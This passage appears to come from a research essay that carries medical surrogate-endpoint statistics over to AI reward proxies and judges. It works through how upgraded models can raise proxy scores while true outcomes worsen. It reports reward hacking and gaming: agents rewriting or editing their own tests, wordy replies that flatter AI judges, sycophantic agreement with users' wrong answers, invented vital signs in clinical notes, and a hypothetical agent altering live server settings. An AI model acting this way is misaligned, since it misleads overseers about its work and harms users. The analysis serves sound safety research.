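To build a record for AI upgrades, a developer first has to decide what counts as an upgrade, for example replacing the underlying model and changing nothing else. For each past upgrade, the developer then needs a randomised comparison of the true outcome under the old and new models. The same version of the judge should measure all the proxy effects, so the developer must have kept the old models or their outputs. If the judge's accuracy varied between upgrades for unrelated reasons, the measured R² would be too low, and Schultzberg shows that collecting more upgrades would not fix this.

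The record must also include the changes that the company rejected. Many companies run a live experiment only after a change has passed an offline check, so their records lack changes with low scores. Schultzberg gives an example in which this gap makes the relation look perfect, although one might expect the narrower range of scores to make it look weaker. The true R² is 0.6, but the record contains only changes with above-average scores. These scores vary so little that almost no variation is left after subtracting the noise. The formula then gives an impossible result, which the standard repair turns into an R² of 1. A developer who knows exactly what the old check was can correct for this, but informal checks often leave no record.

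Even a carefully assembled record would be small. Schultzberg's main example uses 200 past changes. A busy product team might test that many prompt revisions, but not that many new models. The Upworthy analysis started with 4,873 experiments but ended with only 183 comparisons, divided into ten classes of 9 to 27 each. In every class, the data were compatible with no relation.

A company that has replaced its underlying model ten times has ten data points. Suppose it measured every effect perfectly and found a correlation of 0.90. By the standard formula, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.98, or from 0.39 to 0.95 for R². IQWiG requires the whole interval for the correlation to lie at or above 0.85, and the company would need about 86 upgrades to meet that requirement. If the observed correlation were 0.95, 15 would be enough. Measurement noise would increase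 both numbers.

Comparing every model with every other does not solve the problem, because eleven models give 55 pairs but only ten independent differences. The other 45 follow from those ten. Splitting one experiment by country or customer type also produces more data points, and medical researchers do something similar when they treat the hospitals in one large trial as separate trials. But those points all concern the same intervention, so they can't show how the relation varies from one intervention to another.

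Developers could instead train a hundred small models with different data, reward models and training lengths, and measure the true outcome for each. This would give a fairly precise estimate of the relation between proxy and outcome among small models, and show whether it changes with the amount of training or with model size over the range tested. But the next flagship model would be larger than any of the hundred, so applying the estimate to it would still require assuming that it belongs to the same class as the small models, which is the assumption the developers were trying to avoid.

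With so few upgrades, the most relevant check is to predict each upgrade's result from the earlier ones, much as Burzykowski and colleagues predicted the Japanese trials from a separate set of trials. A company with ten upgrades might fit a line to the first four and then predict the other six one at a time, refitting the line after each. A clear failure would be a good reason to stop relying on the proxy for upgrades. Six successes would be weaker evidence, because if each upgrade independently had a one-in-five chance that the relation failed to carry over, all six predictions would still succeed 26 percent of the time.

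## Causal reasons why a good correlate can mislead

A company with only ten past upgrades can't learn much from statistics alone about whether the eleventh will fit the pattern, but it can also ask what would break the pattern. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even when a higher surrogate is good for patients. So knowing whether a treatment raises or lowers the surrogate, and whether a higher surrogate helps or harms patients, isn't enough to tell whether the treatment helps or harms them. This is true even for surrogates that meet several of the formal definitions statisticians had proposed by then.

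VanderWeele (2013) traced the paradox to three causes. The treatment may do harm through a path that bypasses the surrogate. Something else may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, so that they move together without one causing the other. Or the treatment may raise the surrogate in cases where that does little good and lower it where it matters. Greater capability could produce any of these in an AI system, even if the policy doesn't try to deceive its grader.

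### Harm by another path

Suppose an upgrade raises the proxy by a points, each point is worth b in the true outcome, and the upgrade also changes the outcome by c in ways that the proxy does not register. The total effect is

a × b + c.

When a and b are positive, the outcome gets worse if c is negative and larger in size than a × b. In BELLINI, the fatal infections contributed to c.

A hypothetical coding agent shows how greater capability can make a good correlate mislead. Each additional percentage point in the agent's test pass rate raises a measure of how well the product runs by 0.2 points. One upgrade raises the pass rate by 10 points, and the product's score rises by 2. The next raises the pass rate by 15 points, which should add 3 to the score. But the new agent can also change settings on the live servers, which its predecessor never managed to do, and those changes lower the score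 by 4. The score falls by 1 point overall, even though passing a test improves the product as much as before.

Tests of the weaker agent could not have revealed the problem, because an action that an agent cannot take contributes nothing to c. A developer could measure c perfectly on the weaker agent, find that it was zero, and learn nothing about the stronger one.

### A common cause behind the score and the outcome

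Suppose a judge scores support replies for detail. When the model knows the answer, its replies score 8 and solve 90 percent of problems. When it doesn't, they score 4 and solve 50 percent. Each additional point of detail is therefore associated with a solve rate 10 percentage points higher. If the model knows the answer half the time, it solves 70 percent of problems overall.

A new version writes longer replies and scores 2 points higher for detail on every ticket, but it knows no more than the old one. It solves 68 percent of problems, not the 90 percent that the correlation predicts, because customers sometimes miss the useful sentence in a longer reply. This lowers the solution rate by one percentage point for each point of added detail. The model's knowledge caused both the detail and the solutions, and the upgrade added detail without adding knowledge.

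Researchers often build surrogates by fitting the outcome to whatever they can measure after treatment. Margueritte and colleagues warn that a common cause generally biases surrogates built this way. The method can also select a measurement that predicts the outcome well but that the treatment does not change. For the support agent, the customer's mood on arrival is one such measurement.

Reward proxies are especially prone to this problem because the score usually has no effect on the outcome. The quality of a reply affects both the judge's score and whether the customer's problem is solved, but the customer never sees the score. Margueritte and colleagues list this among the hard cases, where researchers can observe only proxies for the variable that carries the effect. An upgrade that raises the score without raising quality leaves the outcome unchanged, or worsens it if the method has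 harmful side effects.

Researchers have already seen AI systems raise their proxy scores without doing better work, for example by writing wordy answers that AI judges favor or by rewriting the tests for their code. It is still hypothetical that any particular upgraded system will find a method its predecessors lacked.

### Gains in the wrong cases

Upgrading a model can raise the average score and still make outcomes worse, even if a higher score helps in every case and the upgrade affects outcomes only through the score. Suppose half the support tickets are about passwords and half are about disputed invoices. On password tickets, the new model raises the score by 3 points, but each point adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of solving the problem, because nearly all of these problems get solved anyway. On invoice tickets, it lowers the score by 1 point, and each point lost reduces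 the chance of solving the problem by 2 percentage points. The average score therefore rises by 1 point, while the share of problems solved falls by 0.85 percentage points.

| | Change in score | Value of each point | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password tickets | +3 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| Invoice tickets | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | +1 | 1.05 | −0.85 |

Multiplying the two averages predicts a gain of 1.05 percentage points, but the true result is a loss of 0.85. The difference is the covariance between the change in score and the value of a point:

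average effect = 1 × 1.05 + (−1.9) = −0.85.

The covariance is negative because the model gained points on ticket types where they were worth little and lost them on types where they were worth a lot. We can see this by recording each ticket's type and doing the sum separately for each type, but not from the average worth of a point (1.05), however precisely we know it.

Training could produce this pattern by itself. An algorithm that maximises the average score will lower the invoice score by 1 point if doing so raises the password score by 3. A weak model may not be able to raise its password scores enough for this tradeoff to occur, but a more capable one might find many small improvements in tone and layout that raise the score on easy tickets. This example is also hypothetical. The collapse in quality that *R-Align* reported might have involved such a tradeoff, but we can't tell from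 a rising reward alone which of the three causes was responsible.

### Conditions that exclude the paradox

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) states three conditions that together rule out the paradox. To express them for average outcomes, let μ₀(s) be the average outcome of old-model replies with score s, and μ₁(s) the average outcome of new-model replies with that score.

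| Condition | For the support agent | What a developer needs to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A higher score goes with a better outcome | Among the old model's replies, μ₀(s) never falls as s rises | Scores and outcomes for the old model |
| The new scores are higher throughout | Whatever threshold one picks, the new model has at least as large a share of replies above it | Scores for both models |
| No harm remains at a given score | μ₁(s) is at least μ₀(s) for every s | Scores and outcomes for both models |

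The proof takes one line. If S₀ and S₁ are the scores under the old and new models, and Y₀ and Y₁ the outcomes, then

E[Y₁] = E[μ₁(S₁)] ≥ E[μ₀(S₁)] ≥ E[μ₀(S₀)] = E[Y₀].

The first inequality holds because no harm remains at a given score. The second holds because the scores have moved up and μ₀ rises with the score.

A developer can test the condition on a stronger policy's scores before measuring any outcomes. The condition is stricter than a rise in the average, and it would have ruled out some of the misleading cases, such as a model that turns a uniform 6 into a mixture of 10s and 2s. But it can hold while scores fall on the tickets that matter. Suppose half the tickets are about passwords and half about invoices, and every password reply goes from 6 to 9 while every invoice reply goes from 7 to 6. The scores change from half 6s and half 7s to half 6s and half 9s. The share of scores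 at or above any given threshold has risen or stayed the same, so the condition holds even though every invoice reply got worse.

The condition about remaining harm matters most, and it is the only one whose testing requires outcomes from the new policy. It fails badly in the example of the longer replies. A line fitted to the old model's results predicts that replies scoring 6 solve 70 percent of problems, but the new model's replies with that score solve only 48 percent.

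*SurrogateParadoxTest*, a software package based on a 2026 paper by Hsiao, Tian and Parast, tests all three conditions without assuming any particular shape for the curves. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025), the same statisticians note that researchers can run such tests in full only on a study that measured the outcome. The results carry over to a later study only if the relation between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same, which the statisticians consider unlikely. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, because a new model could be slightly worse than the old one at a few scores and still be better overall.

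The exact requirement comes from splitting the total effect in two:

E[Y₁] − E[Y₀] = (E[μ₀(S₁)] − E[μ₀(S₀)]) + E[μ₁(S₁) − μ₀(S₁)].

The first part is the gain that the old model's calibration curve predicts. The second is the average difference in outcome between the new model's replies and old replies with the same score. If the curve predicts a gain, the outcome gets worse exactly when the second part is negative and larger in size than the first. A developer can estimate the first part as long as the new scores stay within the range the old model covered, but can't know the second without measuring outcomes under the new model.

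### Comparing two treatments on the same case

Weir and Taylor describe another approach, *principal stratification*, which Frangakis and Rubin introduced. It sorts patients into groups by the pair of surrogate values they would have, one under each of two treatments. Comparing outcomes between treatments within a group gives a causal effect, because the group contains the same kind of patient in both arms. Frangakis and Rubin required a valid surrogate to have *causal necessity*, meaning that the treatment can affect the outcome only in patients whose surrogate it also affects.

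For a judge that passes or fails replies, there are four groups of tickets. Both models pass, both fail, only the new one passes, or only the old one does. Suppose the new model turns a fail into a pass on 20 percent of tickets and a pass into a fail on 10 percent, and has no effect on the outcome elsewhere, so causal necessity holds. If each new pass raises the chance of solving the problem by 5 percentage points and each new fail lowers it by 40, the pass rate rises by 10 points but the share of problems solved changes by

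0.20 × 5 − 0.10 × 40 = −3 points.

The surrogate paradox can therefore occur even with causal necessity. Here too, the new model gained passes where they were worth little.

In medicine, nobody can see which group a patient belongs to, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. Margueritte and colleagues point out that even infinitely many randomised trials would not reveal how the effects on the surrogate and the outcome are related within individuals. AI developers, however, can run both models on the same ticket and compare the two scores. The grouping is still slightly imprecise, because each model draws its replies at random and might pass a ticket on one attempt and fail it on the next. The true outcome is harder to pair. People can grade two replies to the same question, but a live customer who has received one reply can't respond to the other as if they hadn't seen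 the first.

Averages can conceal harm to particular cases. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) defines an individual version of the paradox, in which the treatment harms more people on the true outcome than on the surrogate. Suppose an upgrade lowers the score on 5 percent of tickets, but worsens the outcome on 15 percent and improves it by a similar amount on 30 percent. The average outcome improves, so there is no paradox in the averages, but three times as many tickets have worse outcomes as have lower scores. The paper derives upper and lower bounds from observed data that can sometimes prove or rule out the individual paradox, but in other cases the data do not settle the question.

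Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, plan for the worst pairing instead. Let Δ_Y be the treatment's effect on one person's outcome and Δ_f its effect on f(S), some transformation of that person's surrogate. They measure the usefulness of f by how much it reduces the squared error in predicting Δ_Y, compared with always predicting zero:

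2E[Δ_f × Δ_Y] − E[Δ_f²].

A trial does not determine this number, because it depends on how outcomes under one treatment pair up with outcomes under the other. Liu and colleagues consider all the pairings in a set that fits the data and choose the f with the highest worst-case usefulness. Ignoring the surrogate always scores zero, so the method moves towards ignoring it when the data could be consistent with effects that run in opposite directions. This caution reduces predictive accuracy somewhat when the surrogate is good. A worst-case score of zero means that the evidence is not enough to guarantee a useful surrogate, but it does not prove that the surrogate is bad.

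A positive worst-case score guarantees that E[Δ_f × Δ_Y] is positive for every pairing in the set. Liu and colleagues note that this does not by itself rule out the ordinary paradox in the averages, as the password and invoice tickets show. The effects on score and outcome are +3 and +0.3 for passwords and −1 and −2 for invoices. The two effects have the same sign in each group, and their average product is (0.9 + 2) / 2 = 1.45. Multiplying the score by 0.29 gives a surrogate with a usefulness of 0.42, well above zero. Yet the average surrogate rises by 0.29 while the average outcome falls by 0.85. A developer deciding whether to replace one model with another for all customers needs the two averages to move in the same direction, and so needs the additional conditions that Liu and colleagues give for this.

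The framework can also extend results from one population to another, assuming that people with the same baseline characteristics respond the same way in both and that the original trial included every kind of person in the new population. For a support agent, this could correct for a rise in the share of invoice disputes, but not for a new underlying model, which changes how the agent responds to the same ticket.

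### A relation that must survive new interventions

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat surrogates as part of a general theory of when causal findings carry over to new settings. They start from the observation that a surrogate's success encourages people to look for direct ways to control it. If cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies will develop substances that lower cholesterol, and these will change how cholesterol behaves in the population. A useful surrogate therefore has to keep predicting the outcome after people have started to act on it. This requirement applies to reward proxies from the start, because their scores are meant to be acted on.

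Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram in which arrows represent causes, and mark every mechanism that might differ between the old setting and the new. Leaving a mechanism unmarked amounts to assuming that it is the same in both. Suppose that a treatment x affects the outcome y both directly and through a surrogate z, and that only the surrogate's response to the treatment has changed. Then, if nothing else drives both the choice of treatment and the surrogate, the treatment's effect in the new setting is

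P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z | x).

Here do(x) means that experimenters assigned the treatment, and the asterisk marks the new setting. The first factor comes from the old experiment and gives the chance of the outcome at each surrogate value under treatment x. The second comes from observing how common each surrogate value is among people who receive x in the new setting. Researchers can therefore calculate the effect in the new setting without measuring outcomes there.

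The formula carries over findings about the same treatment, but a stronger policy is a new treatment, for which nobody has measured P(y | do(x), z). Developers could reuse the old policy's values only if the choice of policy affected the outcome solely through the score, as Prentice's condition requires. If the diagram needs a mark on the outcome's own mechanism, for instance because the new agent can change server settings, observing more scores under the new policy will not help.

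Data on the surrogate alone can't determine where the marks belong. Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion" and illustrate this with a finding from Los Angeles that researchers want to apply in New York. People's response to a treatment depends on their age, but the researchers recorded only language skills, which improve with age. Skills are higher in New York, which could be because New Yorkers are older, in which case the researchers need to adjust the result, or because New Yorkers are the same age but learn language earlier, in which case the researchers should leave it alone.

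A developer would face the same difficulty if a new model sounded more confident than the old one. The model might know more, so that its confidence is as well founded as before. Or training might have made it sound more confident at every level of knowledge, so that a confident reply is now weaker evidence of a correct one. Average confidence would rise in either case, so the developer needs evidence other than the model's tone to judge how much it knows.

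### How far the relation can shift

If the relation between proxy and outcome is unlikely to stay exactly the same, a developer can ask how much it would have to change before an apparent improvement became a harm. Hsiao and colleagues developed a way to calculate this by combining one earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome with a new study that measured only the surrogate.

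1. From the earlier study, estimate the curve relating surrogate to outcome in each treatment group.
2. Generate random variations on those curves, in the simplest version by adding smooth random bumps. One setting, σ², controls how large the bumps are, and another, θ, controls how wide they are.
3. Apply each pair of altered curves to the surrogate values from the new study, and calculate the treatment effect on the outcome that would follow.
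4. Repeat several hundred times and count how often the effect is harmful.

Hsiao and colleagues call the share of harmful results the *resilience probability*, a confusing name because a low value is good. The *resilience bound* is a pessimistic estimate of the effect, such as the value that 90 percent of the simulated effects exceed. The *resilience set* contains all settings of σ² and θ for which that bound is not negative.

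They tried the method on two HIV trials that compared three-drug treatment with two-drug treatment. The earlier study was ACTG 320, with 830 patients in this analysis, and the new study had 352. The surrogate was the change in CD4 count over 24 weeks, and the outcome was the change in viral load, which the new study had not measured. With σ² at 1.25 and θ at 2, the resilience probability was 1.4 percent and the resilience bound was 0.41, so harm appeared unlikely, but with both settings at 5, the bound was negative.

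Those results imply that if the width stayed at 2, σ² could roughly triple before the bound reached zero. The margin is this large partly because of how the method generates variations. Narrow bumps go up at some surrogate values and down at others, so they largely cancel when averaged over patients. Wide bumps cancel less. The bumps are also as likely to favour the treatment as to count against it. Developers who train a policy on a proxy have reason to expect variations that mostly count against the new model, because training favours whatever raises the score, including faults that the proxy fails to penalise. If a new model's wrong answers were more persuasive throughout, its replies would be worse than the old model's at almost every score, and nothing would cancel. A developer who borrowed the method for AI would do better to centre the variations on some harm and ask how much harm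 the upgrade could tolerate.

Hsiao and colleagues acknowledge that a single earlier study also gives little guidance on realistic values for σ² and θ, and suggest that several earlier studies could show how much the curves usually vary. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) extends the approach to several studies and relaxes the usual assumptions about how results carry over between them. An AI company using this approach would estimate the curve separately for each past model and measure how far it moved at each upgrade. The company would still have to judge whether the next upgrade could move the curve further than any earlier one did.

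### Optimisation as a feedback loop

All of these methods compare two fixed treatments, but training changes a policy thousands of times and uses the score to choose each change. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* proposes to study this process as a feedback control system. Its example is the Watt governor, a device that adjusts a steam engine's supply of steam to match demand. Supply follows demand only because the governor keeps correcting it, so the relation between the two is a property of the whole machine.

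Optimising a proxy also relies on feedback, here to make improvements in the score correspond to improvements in the target. The talk calls this correspondence *matching* and argues that it matters more than correlation for understanding reward hacking. Optimisation stops being useful when its improvements to the proxy no longer match improvements in the target.

Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment fits this description, because changes that the specialised judge favoured raised the larger judge's ratings early in training and lowered them later. Even if the two judges' ratings had correlated highly on the starting policy's stories, the researchers could not have used that correlation to predict when the effect would reverse.

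Validating a reward model on a fixed set of outputs tests only one of the factors that matching depends on. Matching also depends on which changes the policy can make and which of them the training algorithm finds first. A more capable policy can change both of these even if the reward model stays the same.

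## How far a stronger policy can move before the guarantee fails

Testing a proxy on a weak policy is less informative about a stronger policy the more their outputs differ. Several formal results describe how large this difference can be before a higher proxy score no longer guarantees a better true outcome.

### Proxies that no policy can exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a very strict standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy *unhackable* for a set of policies if it never ranks two of them in the opposite order to the true outcome. Ties are allowed.

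Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, it has eight possible policies, and the proxy is unhackable. A policy with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the counted rooms, so it never cleans fewer rooms in total, even if only the other policy cleans the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

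Whether a proxy is hackable can depend on the robot's capability. Suppose the robot in the example is weak, with a battery that lasts for only one room. The attic-only proxy is then unhackable, because the owner never prefers another single room to the attic. With a battery that lasts for two rooms, the robot can clean the bedroom and the kitchen, and the proxy ranks this below cleaning the attic alone, even though the owner prefers it. A developer who checked every policy available to the weak robot would not have found this mistake.

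The standard is almost impossible to meet for policies that act at random, as language models do. If the robot can clean each room with any probability, even the proxy that counts two rooms fails, because it ranks a robot that cleans the attic half the time above one that always cleans the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all such policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true outcome does or give them all the same score. This is because a policy's average score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action. Unless the proxy weights the actions in effectively the same proportions as the true outcome, some small trade between actions will raise one sum and lower the other. Considering only policies with nearly the best possible score doesn't help, because they can still make such trades.

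Any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike has at least one imperfect but informative proxy that is unhackable. A developer choosing between ten finished models could therefore have a safe proxy, but to be sure of that, they would need to know how the models rank on the true outcome.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is arguably too strict. It treats a tiny misranking as seriously as a disastrous one, and it counts pairs of policies that would never arise in training. A more useful guarantee would depend on how accurate the proxy is and how far the policy moves.

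### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give such a guarantee in *Correlated Proxies*. They require only that the proxy and the true outcome have a positive correlation r under a base policy, which corresponds to the tested policy here. They call a result reward hacking only if the optimised policy's true outcome is worse than the base policy's. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But the optimised policy blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

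Human drivers almost never block a ramp, so the bound includes a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. For each output y, let

w(y) = π₁(y) / π₀(y)

be the factor by which the new policy makes that output more or less likely. Under the tested policy, w has an average of 1. Its variance is the *chi-squared divergence*, D. If the tested policy writes short and long replies equally often and the new one writes 80 percent long ones, D is 0.36.

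Now rescale the proxy score S and the true outcome Y so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the tested policy. Moving to the new policy changes the average of any quantity by its covariance with w. The rise in the score is therefore g = Cov(w, S), and the true gain is Cov(w, Y). Both w and Y can be split into a part that follows the score and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

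w = 1 + gS + u, where u has variance D − g²

Y = rS + e, where e has variance 1 − r²

The true gain is then rg + Cov(u, e). A covariance can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, so

true gain ≥ rg − √[(1 − r²)(D − g²)].

This is the bound that Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive by a longer route. Rearranging it shows that improvement is certain when

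g² > (1 − r²) × D.

The earlier bound from Laidlaw and colleagues is (g − √[(1 − r²)D]) / r. It becomes positive at the same point as the newer bound but guarantees a smaller gain beyond it. The newer bound is the best possible given only g, r and D, because the real gain equals the bound for at least one true outcome that fits the evidence. That outcome is bad on the outputs that the new policy produces more often than their scores explain.

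Geometrically, r is the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the true outcome, and g/√D is the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the direction in which the policy moved. The condition is met, and improvement is certain, if the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so the policy must move within about 64 degrees of the proxy's direction for improvement to be guaranteed.

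The condition always holds when a judge passes or fails each reply and the developer keeps a random reply from those that pass. Then w depends only on the verdict, so u is zero and the true gain is exactly rg. If 60 percent of replies pass and the correlation is 0.5, the score rises by 0.82 standard deviations and the true outcome by 0.41. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves a related result for training a policy to imitate its own successful attempts. The gain from using a proxy for success, relative to using real successes, depends on the correlation between the proxy and real success and on how strongly the choice of action affects each. But this covers only one round, because the next round starts from a new policy, under which the correlation may be different.

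A new policy can fail the condition and still be an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a policy improves both the proxy and the true outcome, but no policy makes their bound positive.

### The correlation that best-of-n requires

In best-of-n sampling, D has a simple formula. The winner's position in the tested policy's ranking, measured from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, has density w = nqⁿ⁻¹ at position q. Averaging w² over all positions and subtracting 1 gives

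D = n² / (2n − 1) − 1 = (n − 1)² / (2n − 1).

For large n, this is about n/2. If the scores are normally distributed, g is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which grows much more slowly. The table gives the correlation needed to guarantee improvement. It also gives the true gain when the correlation is 0.9, both in the worst case and when the proxy's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality.

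| n | Divergence D | Rise in score g | Correlation needed | True gain at r = 0.9, worst case | True gain at r = 0.9, bell-curve errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 4.26 | 1.54 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 49.3 | 2.51 | 0.93 | −0.60 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 3.24 | 0.99 | −6.72 | 2.92 |

The correlation is the same in the last two columns, so the gap between them comes entirely from the shape of the proxy's errors. In the worst case for n = 100, the true outcome rises with the score for the lowest-scoring 96 percent of outputs and then falls steeply. Roughly the highest-scoring 1 percent are worse than the average output. Those outputs hardly affect the correlation, but best-of-100 selects mostly from them. A developer who labelled 1,000 random outputs would see only about ten of them.

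These figures describe replies to a single prompt. Across many prompts, scores also vary because some prompts are easier than others. Best-of-n can't exploit that variation, since it chooses between replies to the same prompt. If half the variance in scores comes from the prompts, a correlation measured across all replies has to reach 0.85 at n = 10 instead of 0.67.

The guarantee is harder to obtain for training with a KL penalty than for best-of-n. If scores are normally distributed, the ideal policy under a KL penalty has a chi-squared divergence of D = exp(g²) − 1, where g is the rise in average score in standard deviations. A rise of 2.5 gives a D of about 517, compared with 49 for best-of-100, and the guarantee then requires a correlation of 0.994. The penalised policy puts more of its probability on outputs that the tested policy very rarely produced. Chi-squared divergence penalises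 this much more heavily than KL divergence does, so Laidlaw and colleagues recommend it as the training penalty.

### Outputs that the tested policy never produces

An output that is rare under the tested policy but common under the new one adds a lot to D. Suppose a coding agent edits its own test files in 1 task in 10,000, and its successor does so in 1 in 10. That change alone raises D to about 100. Even if the successor's score is two standard deviations higher, the correlation would have to exceed 0.98 to guarantee an improvement.

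If the old agent never edited the files, D is infinite and even a high correlation gives no guarantee. The correlation doesn't cover outputs that the tested policy never produces, so the true outcome could be arbitrarily bad there. Liu, Sun and Zheng make the same point, and their theorem, like the earlier one, excludes policies that do anything the base policy never does. A new model that is valuable because it can do new things would usually fall outside both theorems.

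For a system that acts over many steps, developers also have to compare the situations that the policies reach. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated giving insulin to people with diabetes, using a policy optimised for a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. At each step, this policy chose only slightly lower doses than the base policy, but the differences accumulated and patients' blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range. The researchers also prove that no penalty based only on how the policies' choices of action differ in each situation can guarantee improvement in general. Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations for a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt, but the two comparisons can differ greatly for an agent that takes hundreds of actions in the outside world.

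Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on five tasks, including traffic, insulin and the training of a language model. The optimised policy did worse than the base policy on all five tasks without a penalty, but better on all five with a chi-squared penalty on the situations and actions reached. However, the reported results use the penalty strength that gave the best true outcome in each task, and a developer relying on a proxy would not be able to see that outcome.

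### The shape of the proxy's error

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of it, which differ greatly in how much harm they do. In the *regressional* form, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. In the *extremal* form, selection reaches extreme cases where the usual relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds. In the *causal* form, someone raises the measure in a way that does not affect the goal, as when a model writes longer replies without knowing more. In the *adversarial* form, an agent with other aims deliberately exploits the measure.

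The regressional form alone is fairly harmless. Let the score U be the true outcome V plus an independent error X, each following a bell curve and measured from its average. Then

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)].

Suppose the true quality of support replies has a standard deviation of 8 points and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 6. The scores then have a standard deviation of 10, and true quality accounts for 64/100 of their variance. The highest-scoring of 100 replies scores about 25 points above average, but its true quality is only about 16 points above average. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the figures are about 32 and 21. The judge overstates the gain, but more selection always improves the replies. The correlation between score and true quality is 0.8, which is too low for the worst-case guarantee at n = 100.

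This result depends on both the bell curve and the independence. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with heavy-tailed error, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays arbitrarily close to zero.

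Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy that behaves normally 99 percent of the time and produces an output scoring above 1,000 the other 1 percent raises its average score by about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead produces an output scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, the average rises by the same amount and the KL divergence is 0.0003. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50. Because the heavy-tailed policy behaves normally almost all the time, its true outcome may be no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. Chi-squared divergence would detect both policies, because it is about 100,000 for the first and 100 million for the second.

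The result is much better when the errors are *light-tailed*, such as those that follow a bell curve, and independent of the true outcome. If the true outcome also has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises it without limit. The errors must be independent for this to hold. In one of the paper's examples, the score is right on average at every level of quality and its errors are light-tailed, but the judge makes large errors on middling outputs and none on very good or very bad ones. Almost all the highest scores then go to middling outputs that the judge has overrated. However high a score the developer requires, the selected outputs are on average less than one standard deviation better than the starting average.

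Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings with both models and used the larger one to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger reward model on random strings. They also searched for strings with very high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string they found in 1 percent of its outputs would have had a KL divergence of more than 13 but would have raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so stronger optimisation might still find a heavy tail.

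Other researchers had already seen the true outcome fall when they optimised small reward models. This shouldn't happen if the models' errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably related to quality, perhaps because outputs that a reward model overrates also tend to have features people dislike. If so, measuring the tails would not be enough to show that a proxy is safe.

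Developers can remove a heavy tail by capping the score, but the cap may create a new error. A stock-trading agent whose reward is capped at both ends would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### A small average error can hide a large loss

A developer might instead ask how close the proxy is to the true outcome on average, and what the policy loses by training on it. *Regret* is the amount by which the resulting policy falls short of the one that training on the true outcome would have produced. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, bound it for training with a KL penalty of strength β:

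regret ≤ C × Var(error) / (2β).

The variance is the variance of the proxy's error on outputs like those the developer labelled. C is the largest factor by which training can make any output more common than it was in the labelled set. The calculation has to include the policies between the one trained on the proxy and the one trained on the true outcome.

The paper includes a simple model in which a small error leads to a large loss. Suppose 99.9 percent of a policy's answers are good, and their true value and score are both 0. The other 0.1 percent are bad, with a true value of −1, but the judge gives them a score of +1. The judge's average squared error is 0.004. A developer who labelled 500 random answers would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no bad ones. Yet if β is 0.1, training to the optimum raises the share of bad answers from 0.1 percent to 96 percent. The regret, including the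 KL penalty, is about 1.6. The bound is about 19, so it is correct but far from tight.

Dandapanthula and colleagues observed the same effect in a language model answering trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer. The original model repeated the user's wrong answer only 3.1 percent of the time, but the judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimising for its score raised this error rate to 37.7 percent. When they corrected the judge using 256 labelled answers from the original model and optimised again, the error rate stayed above 33 percent. Nearly all of those answers were correct, so few of the labels covered the wrong answers that the judge overrated. When they instead drew the 256 answers from a distribution designed to cover what optimisation might favour, the error rate fell to 2.1 percent.

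In a second experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs such as blood pressure, even when the model had invented them. The researchers used eight labelled notes to revise the judge's instructions, with GPT-5.6 Terra standing in for a physician. When the labelled notes came from the original model, training raised the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs from 1.6 to 19.8 percent. When they came from the specially designed distribution, the share after training was 1.0 percent.

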